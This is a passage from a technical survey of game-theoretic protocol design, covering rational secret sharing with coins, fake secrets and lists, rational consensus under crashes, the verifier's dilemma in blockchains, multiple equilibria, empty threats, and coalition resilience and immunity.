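2. Each participant picks a secret coin, which is 1 with probability α. It splits the coin into two bits that each look random but whose exclusive-or is the coin, and sends one bit to each of the others.
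3. B now holds one bit of C's coin, and A holds the other. B combines its bit with its own coin by exclusive-or and sends A the result. A combines this with its own bit of C's coin, which tells it whether B's and C's coins are equal, but not what they are. C does the same for B, and A for C.
4. Each participant can now work out the exclusive-or of all three coins. It sends its share only if both this value and its own coin are 1.
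5. If the shares that arrive fit an honest attempt that failed, they ask the dealer to start again. Otherwise they stop.

If two coins are 1, the exclusive-or is 0 and nobody sends anything. If one coin is 1, only its owner sends a share, so the other two participants have two shares each, too few to reconstruct the secret. If all three are 1, everyone sends a share and learns the secret. So when participants comply, either all of them learn the secret or none does.

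Now suppose A's coin and the exclusive-or are both 1, so A is supposed to send. It knows that the other two coins are equal. They are both 1 with probability α² and both 0 with probability (1 − α)², so the chance that A learns the secret alone by withholding is α²/(α² + (1 − α)²). Complying is better if

$$10\cdot\frac{\alpha^2}{\alpha^2+(1-\alpha)^2}<2\;\iff\;4\alpha^2<(1-\alpha)^2\;\iff\;\alpha<\tfrac13.$$

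At α = 1/3, cheating succeeds with probability (1/9)/(5/9) = 1/5 and yields exactly 2. This agrees with Halpern and Teague's Theorem 3.2, by which any payoffs satisfying U1–U3 have a threshold below which the protocol is an equilibrium that survives the deletion of dominated strategies. The threshold for these payoffs is 1/3. A fair coin would be worse here than in the simple version because A would know that the other coins match, so cheating would succeed half the time and yield 5.

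A gains nothing from the other deviations. It can change how often its own coin is 1, but the others choose their coins independently, so its odds when it is about to send stay the same. If it withholds a bit in step 2 or 3, the others stop. If it sends a wrong bit in step 3, one of the others may miscalculate, and the protocol may end without anyone learning the secret.

All three coins are 1 with probability α³, and each attempt has five steps, so the expected running time is 5/α³ rounds. Just below α = 1/3 this is about 135 rounds, and at α = 0.3 it is 185. Under U1, messages and delay don't affect payoffs, which is a generous assumption for a protocol this long. If each round reduced a participant's payoff by 0.02, then 135 rounds would reduce it by 2.7, more than the secret is worth to the participant when everyone learns it.

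### Fake secrets

Halpern and Teague also claimed that two participants can't reconstruct a secret shared between them, even with a random ending, but Gordon and Katz showed that they can. Halpern and Teague's proof assumed that the dealer always hands out shares of the real secret, and Gordon and Katz saw no reason for that restriction.

Suppose everyone knows that the secret is a digit from 0 to 9. Working modulo 13, the dealer can use 10, 11 and 12 as fakes. In each attempt, the dealer shares the real secret with probability β and a fake otherwise, and nobody can tell which from a single share. Everyone broadcasts their share and combines the shares. If the result is a digit, it is the secret; otherwise, they try again. If anyone fails to send and the others can't recover the secret, the others never send again.

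Write U⁺ for a participant's payoff when it alone learns the secret, U when everyone does and U⁻ when nobody does. A participant that withholds its share learns the secret alone with probability β and otherwise never learns it, so it complies if

$$U>\beta U^{+}+(1-\beta)U^{-}.$$

With payoffs of 10, 2 and 0, β must be below 1/5, and the protocol takes a little over five attempts on average. The advantage over the coin protocol grows with the temptation to cheat. The table keeps the payoffs for shared knowledge and ignorance at 2 and 0 and gives the expected number of attempts when β is at its limit.

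| Payoff from learning alone | α must be below | Attempts with coins | β must be below | Attempts with fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/3 | 27 | 1/5 | 5 |
| 100 | 1/8 | 512 | 1/50 | 50 |
| 1,000 | about 1/23 | about 12,700 | 1/500 | 500 |

The protocol of Gordon and Katz also works unchanged for larger groups. Halpern and Teague instead divide a larger group into three parts, each of which sends its shares to a leader. Gordon and Katz point out that this creates an unwelcome second equilibrium, in which the three leaders reconstruct the secret and keep it to themselves.

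Both protocols need the dealer to return for every attempt, but a dealer who is always available could simply announce the secret. Gordon and Katz therefore let the participants replace the dealer with a secure computation, a cryptographic procedure that takes their original shares as inputs and gives each participant a new share of either the real secret or a fake one.

Kol and Naor, in *Cryptography and Game Theory* (2008), object that encryption that can be broken by trying every key brings back a last round. Suppose each participant tries one decryption key per attempt. Once it has tried every key, it can read the others' original shares from the messages of the first attempt and no longer needs their cooperation. The attempt in which it tries the final key is in effect the last round, and backward induction can start from there. Their protocol avoids this with an encryption scheme in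 which most public keys are "meaningless", so that a message encrypted with one can't be recovered even with unlimited computing power. Participants find out whether a key was meaningful only after everyone has sent their encrypted shares. The shares sent in every attempt before the last therefore can't be recovered.

How much this objection matters depends on how one treats very unlikely events. With β = 0.19, the chance that the protocol lasts even 200 attempts is below one in a billion billion, and trying every key would take far longer. An analyst who ignores negligible gains can therefore ignore the objection. Kol and Naor do not ignore it, because backward induction carries the problem back to the first round from a round that the players will almost certainly never reach.

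### Taking turns

All these protocols need participants to broadcast at the same moment. On an ordinary network, a participant can wait to see what the others send, and if everyone waits, nobody sends anything. Kol and Naor, in *Games For Exchanging Information* (2008), found a way to avoid this requirement.

In the two-party case, the dealer gives each party a list of possible secrets. One list might be 4, 9, 2 and the other 4, 9, 2, 7, 1, 8. The real secret is 7, the first item that appears only on the longer list. Neither party knows whether its list is the longer one. In each round, the parties are supposed to take turns sending their next item. In round 4, the party with the longer list sends 7 and the other has nothing left to send. Both parties learn from this silence that 7 is the secret. In the full protocol, the dealer also masks the items so a party can't guess the secret from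 a value that keeps recurring on its list.

The speaking order matters. If the party with the shorter list went first in round 4, the other would learn from its silence that 7 was the secret and could leave without sending it. The dealer therefore picks a random order for every round and gives the shorter list to the party that speaks last in the decisive one. The party with the longer list must then send 7 before it knows that 7 is the secret. It could stop and guess that its next item is the secret, but if the dealer makes each round unlikely enough to be the decisive one, the party does better by continuing.

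In round 4 the party with the shorter list could also make up a number, to make the other think the game was still going on. To prevent this, the dealer attaches a tag t to each item x and gives the other party two numbers, b and c = bx + t. The other party accepts an item only if it fits this equation. To pass off a false item, a cheat would have to guess b. It loses nothing if the guess is wrong, since it already knows the secret, so it gains very slightly on average by trying. The protocol is therefore only an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating. Longer tags make ε smaller, but it can't reach zero, because Kol and Naor prove that no exact equilibrium exists for two parties who take turns.

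They also prove that with broadcast alone and no returning dealer, two parties can't have an exact equilibrium if their shares come from a finite set, even if they broadcast simultaneously. Each round that passes without an ending rules out some combinations of shares. If there are only finitely many, the parties eventually reach a round they recognise as the last. The lists avoid this because their length has no limit.

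### When the designer doesn't know the payoffs

The designer must choose α or β before the participants play, and the right value depends on the participants' payoffs. Suppose the designer expects payoffs of 10, 2 and 0 and sets β to 0.19. Withholding a share then yields 1.9 on average, less than the 2 from complying, so participants comply. If learning the secret alone is actually worth 11 to one participant, withholding yields 2.09, and that participant withholds in the first round. Overestimating this payoff only makes the protocol slower, but underestimating it even slightly can stop the protocol from working at all.

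Halpern and Teague think it reasonable to assume that a designer can find a safe bound, since α need only be small enough. Asharov and Lindell are more doubtful in *Utility Dependence in Correct and Fair Rational Secret Sharing* (2009). People may not know their own payoffs, and those who do may have reasons to misstate them. Someone who would gain a great deal from exclusive knowledge would want the designer to underestimate that gain, because a larger β makes cheating more profitable.

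Halpern and Teague had left open whether a single protocol could work for all payoffs that satisfy U1–U3, and Asharov and Lindell prove that for two parties none can. Suppose an attack on a protocol left only the attacker with the secret one time in a thousand. A party that gets 2 when both learn the secret and 3,000 when it alone learns would expect at least 3 from the attack, so it would attack. A protocol that is an equilibrium for all such payoffs therefore can't allow any attack of this kind, however rarely it succeeds, so it must be fair even against a malicious participant. But cryptographers had known since the 1980s that no protocol can guarantee this kind of fairness to two parties who take turns.

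For simultaneous messages, Asharov and Lindell use a separate argument about a party that stops just before sending its message in some round. It still receives the other's message, so it is one message ahead. If that message makes it much more likely than the other to know the secret, stopping pays. Write U⁻⁻ for the payoff of a party when only the other learns. The lead that either party can gain in one round must then stay below about 2β, where β is now defined as

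$$\beta=\frac{U-U^{--}}{U^{+}-U^{--}}.$$

Both parties start with almost no chance of guessing a long secret and must end up certain of it, so they need many small steps. Asharov and Lindell show that the expected number of rounds must exceed 1/(8√β). This bound is very weak for moderate payoffs. With U = 2 and U⁻⁻ = 0, it is below one round when U⁺ is 10. When U⁺ is a million, it is about 88 rounds, whereas using fake secrets would take half a million attempts. But the bound grows without limit as U⁺ rises, so no protocol with a fixed expected length can be an equilibrium for all payoffs.

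With three or more participants, a designer can sometimes avoid the problem by assuming a little more about what they want. Suppose each would like to be the only one to learn the secret but, once anyone else knows it, doesn't care how many others do. Asharov and Lindell then let one participant learn early. With three participants, all of whom are necessary, the protocol works as follows:

1. The dealer picks a random number r and shares both r and the secret s so that reconstructing either takes all three participants. It also shares the exclusive-or of r and s so that any two can reconstruct it.
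2. The participants reconstruct r, which tells them nothing about s.
3. A and then B broadcast their shares of s. C now has three shares and learns the secret. If A or B refuses to send, everyone stops.
4. A and B reconstruct the exclusive-or of r and s with fake secrets and β = 1/2, and recover s from it.

In the last step, neither A nor B can become the only one who knows the secret, because C already knows it. If A withheld a share, A would learn the secret only half the time, so complying is better whatever the exact payoffs. Asharov and Lindell report that Abraham, Dolev and colleagues had already avoided any dependence on payoffs in a 2006 paper, for groups in which fewer than a third of the participants are enough to reconstruct the secret. That paper also deals with coalitions.

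Other payoff assumptions can fail. Katz considers it generally unrealistic to assume that people care only about their average payoff. Someone who prefers a guaranteed payoff of 2 to a one-in-four chance of 10 would comply even in the simple fair-coin protocol. Desmedt (2019), in *Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing*, argues that the payoffs depend on what the secret gives access to. Halpern and Teague's assumptions suit a good that people can keep from one another and that is worth less to each when shared, such as buried treasure, but they wouldn't suit the password to an archive that all the participants want to read.

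### When misleading the others pays

U1 also excludes participants who want the others to believe something false. Such a participant can succeed in the list protocol. Suppose A speaks first in round 2 and sends 9. B's list continues, but B stays silent, so A concludes that 9 is the secret. B knows it isn't, because the decisive round comes only when one of the lists has run out.

Kol and Naor acknowledge this weakness, but reply that B gives up the secret by stopping and that rational parties want the secret above all. Asharov and Lindell don't think this is always true. A competitor that acts on false information may lose its reputation, and B may value that loss more than the secret. If misleading A is worth 3 to B and the secret is worth 2, B does better by stopping. Making the decisive round rarer doesn't help, because B can already be sure that the present round isn't decisive.

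Simultaneous messages can avoid this problem. In Gordon and Katz's protocol, a missing share leaves the others with no answer, so they stop without believing anything false. Asharov and Lindell prove that when two parties take turns, no protocol can be an equilibrium for every value they might place on misleading each other. A designer who knows that value can add rounds that only one party knows are fake. If the other party stops in one of them, its partner recognises the cheating and isn't misled. If following the protocol is worth 2, misleading the partner 3 and getting caught 0, the chance that stopping misleads the partner must be below 2/3. If misleading is worth 100, the chance must be below 2 per cent, which takes many more fake rounds.

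De and Pal later proposed a protocol that does not use simultaneous messages, and they describe it as fair, correct and independent of the value of misleading. If their result and Asharov and Lindell's theorem are both right, the protocol must fall outside the theorem's conditions.

Signatures and tags stop participants from lying about a share that a dealer gave them, but not about inputs they supply themselves. Halpern and Teague give the example of people who each hold a private bit and want to know the exclusive-or of all the bits. Even if a trusted party does the calculation, one person can report the opposite of their true bit. Everyone then receives the wrong answer, and only the liar knows to reverse it.

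## What participants know and which equilibrium they reach

A participant must choose between complying and deviating based only on what it knows. It usually doesn't know which machines are about to crash or whether the others have done their share of the work. Even if compliance is an equilibrium given what participants know, the protocol may have other equilibria, including some in which nothing gets done.

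### One crash rules out an ex post equilibrium

In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, no participant expects to gain on average by deviating, given how likely it thinks the possible failures and private inputs are. In an ex post equilibrium, no participant would gain by deviating even if it knew exactly who would fail, when, and what inputs the others had. A designer who achieves an ex post equilibrium therefore needs no assumptions about how likely failures are.

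In *Rational Consensus*, Halpern and Vilaça (2020) prove that this is impossible for a basic task if even one participant may crash. In their model, n agents must agree on 0 or 1, and each prefers one of the two. Messages arrive in the round they are sent, but an agent that crashes mid-round may reach only some of the others. The agents may only choose a value that at least one of them prefers. The protocol must also be fair, meaning that a value preferred by c of the agents that don't crash must win with probability at least c/n. An agent gets β₀ if its own preference wins, β₁ if the other value wins and β₂ if there is no agreement, where β₀ > β₁ > β₂. Sending messages doesn't reduce an agent's payoff.

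Suppose that agent i prefers 1 and all the others prefer 0. The proof then has four steps:

1. If nobody crashes, 1 must sometimes win, because the protocol is fair.
2. If i crashes before sending anything, the others can't know that anyone preferred 1, so they must choose 0.
3. Starting from the first case, remove i's messages one at a time, latest first. At some point, removing a single message, say from i to j, changes the result from "sometimes 1" to "always 0".
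4. Agent j prefers 0. If j receives that message but acts as if it hadn't, the others see exactly what they would have seen without it, so they choose 0.

Many older protocols reach agreement despite far worse failures than one crash. This is consistent with the theorem, because the agents still agree after j's lie, but on the value j wanted.

### An equilibrium that depends on the odds

In practice j doesn't know that its lie will decide the outcome, and lying at the wrong moment may destroy the agreement. Halpern and Vilaça therefore assign probabilities to the possible crashes and preferences. They show that an ordinary equilibrium exists if at most f agents crash, f + 1 < n, and the probabilities meet two conditions.

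The obvious protocol isn't enough. In it, each agent broadcasts its preference with some random numbers, and for f + 1 rounds every agent relays what it receives. The random numbers then determine which agent's preference becomes the decision. An agent gains nothing by misstating its preference, since that preference matters only if the agent is picked. An agent that sees evidence of cheating, including more than f apparent crashes, declares that there is no agreement.

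Agent 1 can still gain by pretending to crash after round 1, when its own preference is already in the draw. If agent 2 crashed after reaching only agent 1, agent 1's silence keeps agent 2's preference out of the draw and raises agent 1's chance of being picked from 1/n to 1/(n − 1). The risk is that the agreement fails if f other agents really do crash.

Suppose there are ten agents, and getting its way is worth 1 more to agent 1 than losing the draw and 10 more than no agreement. Agent 1 then gains on average by pretending if the useful crash is over 900 times as likely as f other crashes. If f is 5 and each of the other nine agents crashes with probability 1 per cent, exactly five of them crash about once in 83 million runs, so the useful crash has to happen only about once in 92,000 runs. Designing the protocol to survive more crashes makes this deviation safer for agent 1, because f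 is then larger and f other crashes are less likely.

Halpern and Vilaça make three changes:

- The draw includes only agents that still seemed alive in the first round without a new crash, so an agent that pretends to crash usually loses its own place in the draw.
- Agents split their random numbers into shares and reveal them only in the last round, so nobody can predict the draw while there is still time to influence it. Recovering a number takes two shares, so at least two agents must survive.
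- Each message contains a fresh random number, which the recipient must later quote to prove that it received the message.

Suppose an agent knows of ten live agents, itself included, and four of the ten share its preference. If it complies, its preference wins with probability 4/10. If it pretends to crash, only three of the remaining nine share its preference, so the probability falls to 1/3.

The one exception is when an agent is the only one that knows about an earlier crash and can make an earlier round look free of crashes by staying silent. Halpern and Vilaça assume that crashes rarely isolate information in this way. With ten live agents, their condition limits the chance of hiding a crash to 1/10. Even if hiding it always gave the agent the outcome it prefers, its overall chance of getting that outcome would be at most 1/10 + (9/10 × 1/3) = 4/10, the same as from complying.

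Their other condition is that no agent is more likely to crash than another. They consider this reasonable for identical computers. The condition allows correlated crashes, but it fails if everyone knows that one machine is unreliable. The designer doesn't need to know the exact probabilities, because the same protocol works for any that meet both conditions. However, participants must not learn which machines have actually failed, because an agent that can see this on a monitoring page may know enough to lie safely.

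### The verifier's dilemma

Validators also don't know whether a block is valid until they check it, and checking takes work. Suppose checking costs 1, 0.1 per cent of blocks are bad, and signing a bad block costs the signer 500. A validator that signs every block without checking loses 0.5 per block on average, which is less than the cost of checking, so it does better not to check. This problem is called the verifier's dilemma, and the table shows how fines and deliberate errors change the result.

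| Bad blocks | Loss from signing one | Average loss without checking | Does checking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 500 | 0.5 | no |
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 2 | yes |
| 0.01% | 2,000 | 0.2 | no |
| 0.01%, plus 0.5% inserted on purpose | 500 | 2.55 | yes |

A fine that raises the loss above 1,000 makes checking worthwhile, but only while bad blocks remain common enough. If people stop proposing them because validators check, validators have less reason to check. Errors that the designer inserts deliberately avoid this problem because the designer controls how often they occur.

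*BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design* (Reynouard, Gorelkina and Laraki, 2024) reaches the same conclusion for the kind of voting protocol that many ledgers use. As in Clement and colleagues' broadcast game, rational validators expect the worst from Byzantine ones. The paper calls an equilibrium locally stable if it survives small changes in the numbers of Byzantine and rational validators, and globally stable if it holds for all numbers up to stated limits.

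In the standard protocol, honest checking is almost never an equilibrium and never a stable one, while signing without checking is globally stable. Fines make honest checking locally stable. Fines together with deliberate errors make it globally stable, and signing without checking is no longer an equilibrium. Fines alone are not enough for global stability because it must hold even when there are no Byzantine validators, and then there may be no bad blocks to trigger a fine.

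Reynouard and colleagues also consider whether rational validators could deter one another from signing carelessly by halting the ledger for several blocks after someone does. This doesn't work, because Byzantine validators could trigger the halt whenever they liked by signing carelessly themselves.

Another remedy is to pay verifiers only if they prove they did the work. *VeriLLM* (2025) describes a scheme for checking the output of language models that strangers run on their own machines. Each verifier must commit to the result of its computation before it learns which parts it will have to reveal. A verifier that skipped the computation will almost certainly reveal wrong values, get no reward, and lose part of its deposit.

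The dilemma is worse when the loss from a bad result falls on everyone. Some ledgers accept results computed elsewhere unless someone challenges them, so one honest challenger is enough to stop a bad result. *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* (2025) warns that this requirement is harder to meet than it seems, because even a diligent challenger may not earn enough to cover its costs. The paper finds that suitable rewards exist if several challengers can win.

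Without such rewards, more watchers can mean less safety. Economists call this the volunteer's dilemma, and *Incentive Mechanism Design for Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Blockchain Relayers* (2026) cites the classical result that each person becomes less likely to volunteer as the group grows. If volunteering costs c and everyone gains b when at least one person volunteers, then in the symmetric equilibrium each of N people volunteers with probability 1 − (c/b)^(1/(N−1)). With c = 1 and b = 10, the results are:

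| Watchers | Chance that a given one volunteers | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 10 | 23% | 8% |
| 100 | 2% | 10% |

### Enrolling without contributing

A validator can also collect rewards without voting. In the Tendermint consensus protocol, validators vote on a block and then send "commit" messages announcing the decision. *SoK: Design Choices in Tendermint BFT Consensus* (2026) describes a free-rider that sends no vote, waits until the others have decided, and then sends a commit message like everyone else's. It receives a reward if the protocol rewards validators for sending commit messages.

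One remedy is for each commit message to list the validators its sender saw taking part. A validator gets credit only if at least f + 1 messages name it, so at least one witness isn't Byzantine. Rational validators could still agree to vouch for one another.

In *Blockchain Participation Games with Upfront Contribution Commitment*, Zhang (2026) studies users who can stay out, register only, or register and reserve the capacity to do the work if selected. The task succeeds if at least k of the selected users have reserved capacity. One example has six users, each selected with probability 1/2, and k is 2. If the task succeeds, every user gains 3, registered users receive another 1, and selected users who contribute receive a further 1. When registering costs 11/16 and reserving capacity costs 1, there is an equilibrium in which four users register and reserve capacity, one registers only,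 and one stays out.

If all users are equally likely to be selected, the designer can deter users from registering without contributing, at no extra cost. Among the cheapest reward schemes that support full contribution, there is always one that pays only for verified work. Under that scheme, a user who registers but doesn't contribute does worse than one who doesn't register.

When users have unequal chances of being selected, paying only for work can be more expensive than also paying for registration. In Zhang's example, two users are selected with probability 1/3 and 2/3, and one contribution is enough. Each has costs of 5 and gains nothing from success except the reward. The first user needs 15 each time it is selected to cover its costs, and the second is paid the same rate, so the expected total is 15. Paying 3 for registering and 8 for working costs about 12.67.

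### Several equilibria in one protocol

Better rewards don't remove the equilibrium in which all of Zhang's users stay out, because whenever k is at least 2, a user who contributes alone bears the costs and gets nothing. When full contribution is the best possible outcome, it is also an equilibrium, but users can still end up in the one where nobody contributes and nothing is achieved.

In *Rational vs Byzantine Players in Consensus-based Blockchains*, Amoussou-Guenou, Biais and colleagues (2020) find three equilibria in a single voting protocol. Validators take turns proposing a block, and only those who voted for an accepted block get a reward. Byzantine validators propose bad blocks and vote only for bad ones. Suppose there are ten validators, two of them Byzantine, and a block needs six votes to be accepted. Voting costs 1, checking a block costs 2 and the reward is 10. Each rational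 validator loses 100 if a bad block is accepted.

| What rational validators do | Blocks accepted | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody votes | none | 0 |
| Everyone votes without checking | all, including bad ones | −11 |
| The first seven in the order check, the last three don't | only valid ones | 6.6 for checkers, about 8.8 for the others |

In the second equilibrium, everyone loses 11 on average. But a validator that refused to vote would lose 20, because the others would accept the bad blocks anyway.

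In the third, a bad block gets at most five votes, two from Byzantine validators and three from those who don't check. One more careless vote could be enough to accept it, so each checker has a reason to check. This works only if the validators know how many of them are Byzantine. If three were Byzantine, a bad block could get six votes. Reynouard and colleagues criticise the approach for this reason.

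An unwanted equilibrium can also be more attractive than the intended one. TRAP, a consensus protocol by Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, rewards conspirators who betray their conspiracy, and its security proof shows that betrayal is an equilibrium. *Towards Rational Consensus in Honest Majority* (Srivastava and Gujar, 2024) shows that when the protocol runs repeatedly, attacking in every round can be an equilibrium too. The conspirators agree to stop cooperating permanently if anyone betrays them. If each earns 10 per round from the attack and values each round at 90 per cent of the one before, the conspiracy is worth 100 to a member, so no member gains by betraying it for a one-time reward of 50.

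Srivastava and Gujar conclude that designers should ensure a protocol is secure even in its worst equilibrium. They would prefer compliance to be a dominant strategy, as forwarding is in the two-node game when the penalty exceeds the cost. Their protocol meets this standard only for rational participants whose sole aim is to split the ledger.

Attackers also face coordination problems. *Too Late to Slash* (2026) describes slashing as a way to make coordination harder for them. A validator can look for accomplices by signing two conflicting blocks and seeing who follows. This carries no risk unless the protocol has slashing, in which case the validator loses its deposit. But the paper also constructs an equilibrium in which validators coordinate an attack without risking their deposits.

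### Threats that nobody would carry out

A Nash equilibrium may depend on a threat that would hurt whoever carried it out, as it does in Halpern and Vilaça's protocol. An agent that detects cheating must declare that there is no agreement, which gives it β₂, its worst payoff. If it thinks the others may not have noticed the cheating, it would do better to say nothing.

Sequential equilibrium is stricter and excludes such threats. Each participant's strategy must be a best response at every point, including points that the game reaches only if someone deviates. Participants therefore need beliefs about what happened before those points. The analyst derives these beliefs by assuming that everyone makes every possible mistake with some small probability and then letting that probability shrink to zero.

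Halpern and Vilaça show that a slightly modified version of their protocol meets this standard. They assume that an agent that deviates by mistake nearly always also declares "no agreement". If the chance of any mistake is 1 in 1,000, for example, the chance of a mistake without this declaration is only 1 in a million. An agent that detects cheating is then 99.9 per cent sure that agreement is already lost. As the chance of a mistake approaches zero, the agent becomes certain of this, so it loses nothing by carrying out the threat.

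The definition allows this choice of mistakes, but it describes a rational cheat poorly. An agent that lies to get its preferred value wants an agreement, so it would be unlikely to declare that there is none. Another agent that detects the lie and understands the motive has good reason to stay quiet.

### Limited computation

Cryptographic protocols need a weaker notion of equilibrium, because a player with unlimited computing power could break them. *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* (Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen, 2010) illustrates this with a game. Player 1 picks a number x and sends h(x), where h is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Player 2 wins 1 if it replies with x and loses 1 otherwise.

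In ordinary game theory, player 2 wins in every equilibrium, because some strategy always gives the right reply. A computational equilibrium only requires that no player can gain by deviating with an efficient program, apart from gains that become negligible as the numbers get longer. Both players choosing at random is then an equilibrium, because although player 2 nearly always loses, no efficient program would do noticeably better.

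This makes empty threats harder to exclude. Subgame perfection, which Rain and colleagues use for payment channels, requires each player to play optimally at every point in the game. But for any particular h(x), some short program contains x, so playing at random is never optimal.

Dropping the requirement altogether would allow empty threats again. Suppose the rules are as before, except that the players each get 2 if both send 0 and each lose 2 if only one does. It is still a computational equilibrium for both players to choose at random among the nonzero numbers, and player 1 then nearly always wins 1. But if player 1 sends 0, player 2's best reply is obviously 0, and player 1 gets 2. Player 2's plan to answer 0 with a random nonzero number is therefore an empty threat.

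Gradwohl and colleagues define a threat-free equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium in which no player can gain by deviating if the other then responds rationally. Player 2 may fail to invert h, since that failure doesn't threaten player 1, but it can't refuse an easy gain just to deter player 1 from deviating. The definition covers two players who take turns. Gradwohl and colleagues left games with more players, and most games with simultaneous moves, for later work, so the definition doesn't establish whether validators in a large committee would carry out their threats.

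### Small gains and small mistakes

Kol and Naor's list protocol is only an ε-equilibrium, in which a participant may gain up to ε by deviating. One peer-to-peer streaming system uses the same allowance to give its nodes more freedom. The security of such an equilibrium depends on the size of ε. With the original numbers in the verifier's dilemma, a validator that stops checking saves 1 and loses 0.5 per block. Checking is therefore an ε-equilibrium for ε = 0.5, but over a million blocks a validator would gain 500,000 by not checking.

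Stability against small mistakes is a different requirement, under which compliance must remain the best choice even if the others occasionally fail to comply. Sending a share of a secret fails this requirement when the others' shares are already enough to reconstruct it, because withholding weakly dominates sending. The requirement is met when the two nodes forward a packet in turn. If the first node gains 1 from delivery and loses 0.2 by forwarding, forwarding is the better choice as long as the second node fails less than 80 per cent of the time. A designer can report this threshold as a safety margin.

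Bad equilibria can have large margins too, so occasional mistakes won't end them. In the ten-validator example, suppose nobody is voting and one validator knows that a block is valid. Its vote earns the reward only if at least five of the other seven rational validators also vote. Since the reward is ten times the cost of voting, voting is worthwhile only if this happens more than 10 per cent of the time, which requires each of the seven to vote with a probability of about 40 per cent.

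### Default software

A designer might reply that participants never have to choose between equilibria, because they all install software that follows the protocol. This is a good answer to the problem of silence, because if well over 40 per cent of validators vote automatically, voting is profitable for the rest too. After a long outage, however, the first validators to return may again find too few others voting.

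Default software helps less if compliance isn't an equilibrium. A validator that saves 0.5 per block by not checking would recover 10,000 spent on modified software after 20,000 blocks, and others could then copy the software for free. Reynouard and colleagues cite documented cases of Ethereum miners who broke the protocol's rules to increase their rewards. Defaults also don't stop a group that has found a more profitable equilibrium together, like the conspirators in TRAP.

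Many people may never change their software. Reynouard and colleagues count as honest anyone who is unable or unwilling to change the code. If enough of these users check blocks, the ledger is safe, but a rational validator then has even less reason to check. A designer who relies on them must estimate how many there are, which brings back the kind of threshold assumption the equilibrium argument was supposed to replace.

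## Coalitions and malicious participants

Participants may agree to deviate together, and some will deviate for reasons the analyst left out of the payoffs. In their 2011 survey, Abraham and colleagues use two small games to show how an equilibrium can fail in each case.

### Groups that gain together

In one game, each of n players chooses 0 or 1. If everyone chooses 0, everyone gets a payoff of 1. If exactly two players choose 1, those two get 2 each and the rest get nothing. In all other cases, nobody gets anything. Everyone choosing 0 is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switches alone reduces its own payoff from 1 to 0. But two players who switch together get 2 each instead of 1.

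A protocol is k-resilient if no group of up to k participants can gain by deviating together. In the survey's version, for every such group K and every joint deviation $\tau_K$, at least one member i must satisfy

$$u_i(\tau_K,\sigma_{-K})\le u_i(\sigma).$$

A Nash equilibrium is therefore the same as a 1-resilient protocol. Everyone choosing 0 is 1-resilient but not 2-resilient.

This version counts a deviation only if every member of the group gains. In a 2006 paper, Abraham and colleagues used a stricter version, in which a protocol fails if even one member gains. They did so because one participant may control the others by hijacking their machines, threatening them or paying them. Rain and colleagues' test for payment channels instead adds up the members' payoffs, which allows for side payments.

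The choice of definition can change the result. In the same game, A and B choosing 1 while everyone else chooses 0 is also an equilibrium. The table gives the size of the smallest group that can gain when there are at least five players.

| Equilibrium | Every member must gain | The total must rise | One member must gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Only A and B choose 1 | no such group | 5 | 2 |

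When only A and B choose 1, they already get the highest possible payoff, and no group without them can get anything. But if C controls A, C can raise its own payoff from 0 to 2 by making A choose 0 and choosing 1 itself. If A and B both switch back to 0, everyone gets 1, so a group of five that includes them gets 5 in total instead of 4, which is enough to compensate A and B.

Group members may also need to talk while the protocol is running. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007) give roughly this example in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*. One player gets 1 for passing, 5 for correctly guessing another player's private bit, and −5 for guessing wrong. A blind guess is worth 0 on average, so the player passes. But if the owner of the bit shares in the winnings, it can reveal the bit and both players gain. The 2007 definition of k-resilience therefore lets group members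 exchange private messages.

Some games have no 2-resilient equilibrium. In the Forwarder's Dilemma without penalties, the only equilibrium is for both nodes to drop messages, but both would gain by switching together to forwarding them. A designer would welcome this deviation, but it still violates 2-resilience.

### One irrational departure

In the survey's other game, each of n players either stays to bargain or goes home. If they all stay, each gets 2. Anyone who goes home gets 1, and anyone who stays when someone else has gone home gets 0. Everyone staying is k-resilient for every k below n, because 2 is the most any player can get. But if one of 100 players goes home for no good reason, the 99 who stay get 0.

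Even the risk of a mistake can be enough to end the bargaining. Suppose each of 100 players leaves by accident 1 per cent of the time. The probability that the other 99 all stay is then only 37 per cent, so a player who stays gets 0.74 on average. A rational player who knows this leaves and gets 1. Staying is worthwhile only if each player leaves by accident less than about 0.7 per cent of the time, or about 0.07 per cent with 1,000 players.

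*Leveraging Altruism in Cooperative Services* (Martin, 2007) cites a real example of such a fault. Because of a configuration error, one router advertised itself as the best route for most internet traffic, which disrupted connections worldwide for more than two hours. Better incentives wouldn't have prevented this, since the router's owner had nothing to gain.

A protocol is t-immune if up to t participants can't make the others worse off, whatever they do. For every set T of up to t participants, every joint strategy $\tau_T$ and every participant i outside T,

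$$u_i(\tau_T,\sigma_{-T})\ge u_i(\sigma).$$

The profile in which everyone stays is not even 1-immune. The profile in which everyone goes home is t-immune for every t, because a player who goes home gets 1 whatever the others do. It is also an equilibrium, and no group smaller than n can improve on it, but nobody bargains. A designer would do better to change the rules so that bargaining succeeds even if up to t players leave, which would make the profile in which everyone stays t-immune too.

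The 2006 paper by Abraham and colleagues also describes t-immunity as covering the case where the designer is wrong about what up to t players want, and their true payoffs could be anything. An analyst can narrow this requirement by considering only the mistakes that seem likely. In a file-sharing network, for example, the designer might overlook that some users may simply enjoy providing files to others.

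### Colluders with outside help

A protocol is (k,t)-robust if it is t-immune and no group of up to k rational participants can gain by deviating, whatever up to t Byzantine participants do. Using the version in which every member must gain, this means that for every group K and every separate set T of these sizes, at least one member i of K satisfies

$$u_i(\varphi_K,\tau_T,\sigma_{-(K\cup T)})\le u_i(\tau_T,\sigma_{-T})$$

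for all joint strategies $\varphi_K$ and $\tau_T$. Both sides of the inequality use the same Byzantine behaviour. Complying must therefore be best even for a group that knows who the Byzantine participants are and what they will do.

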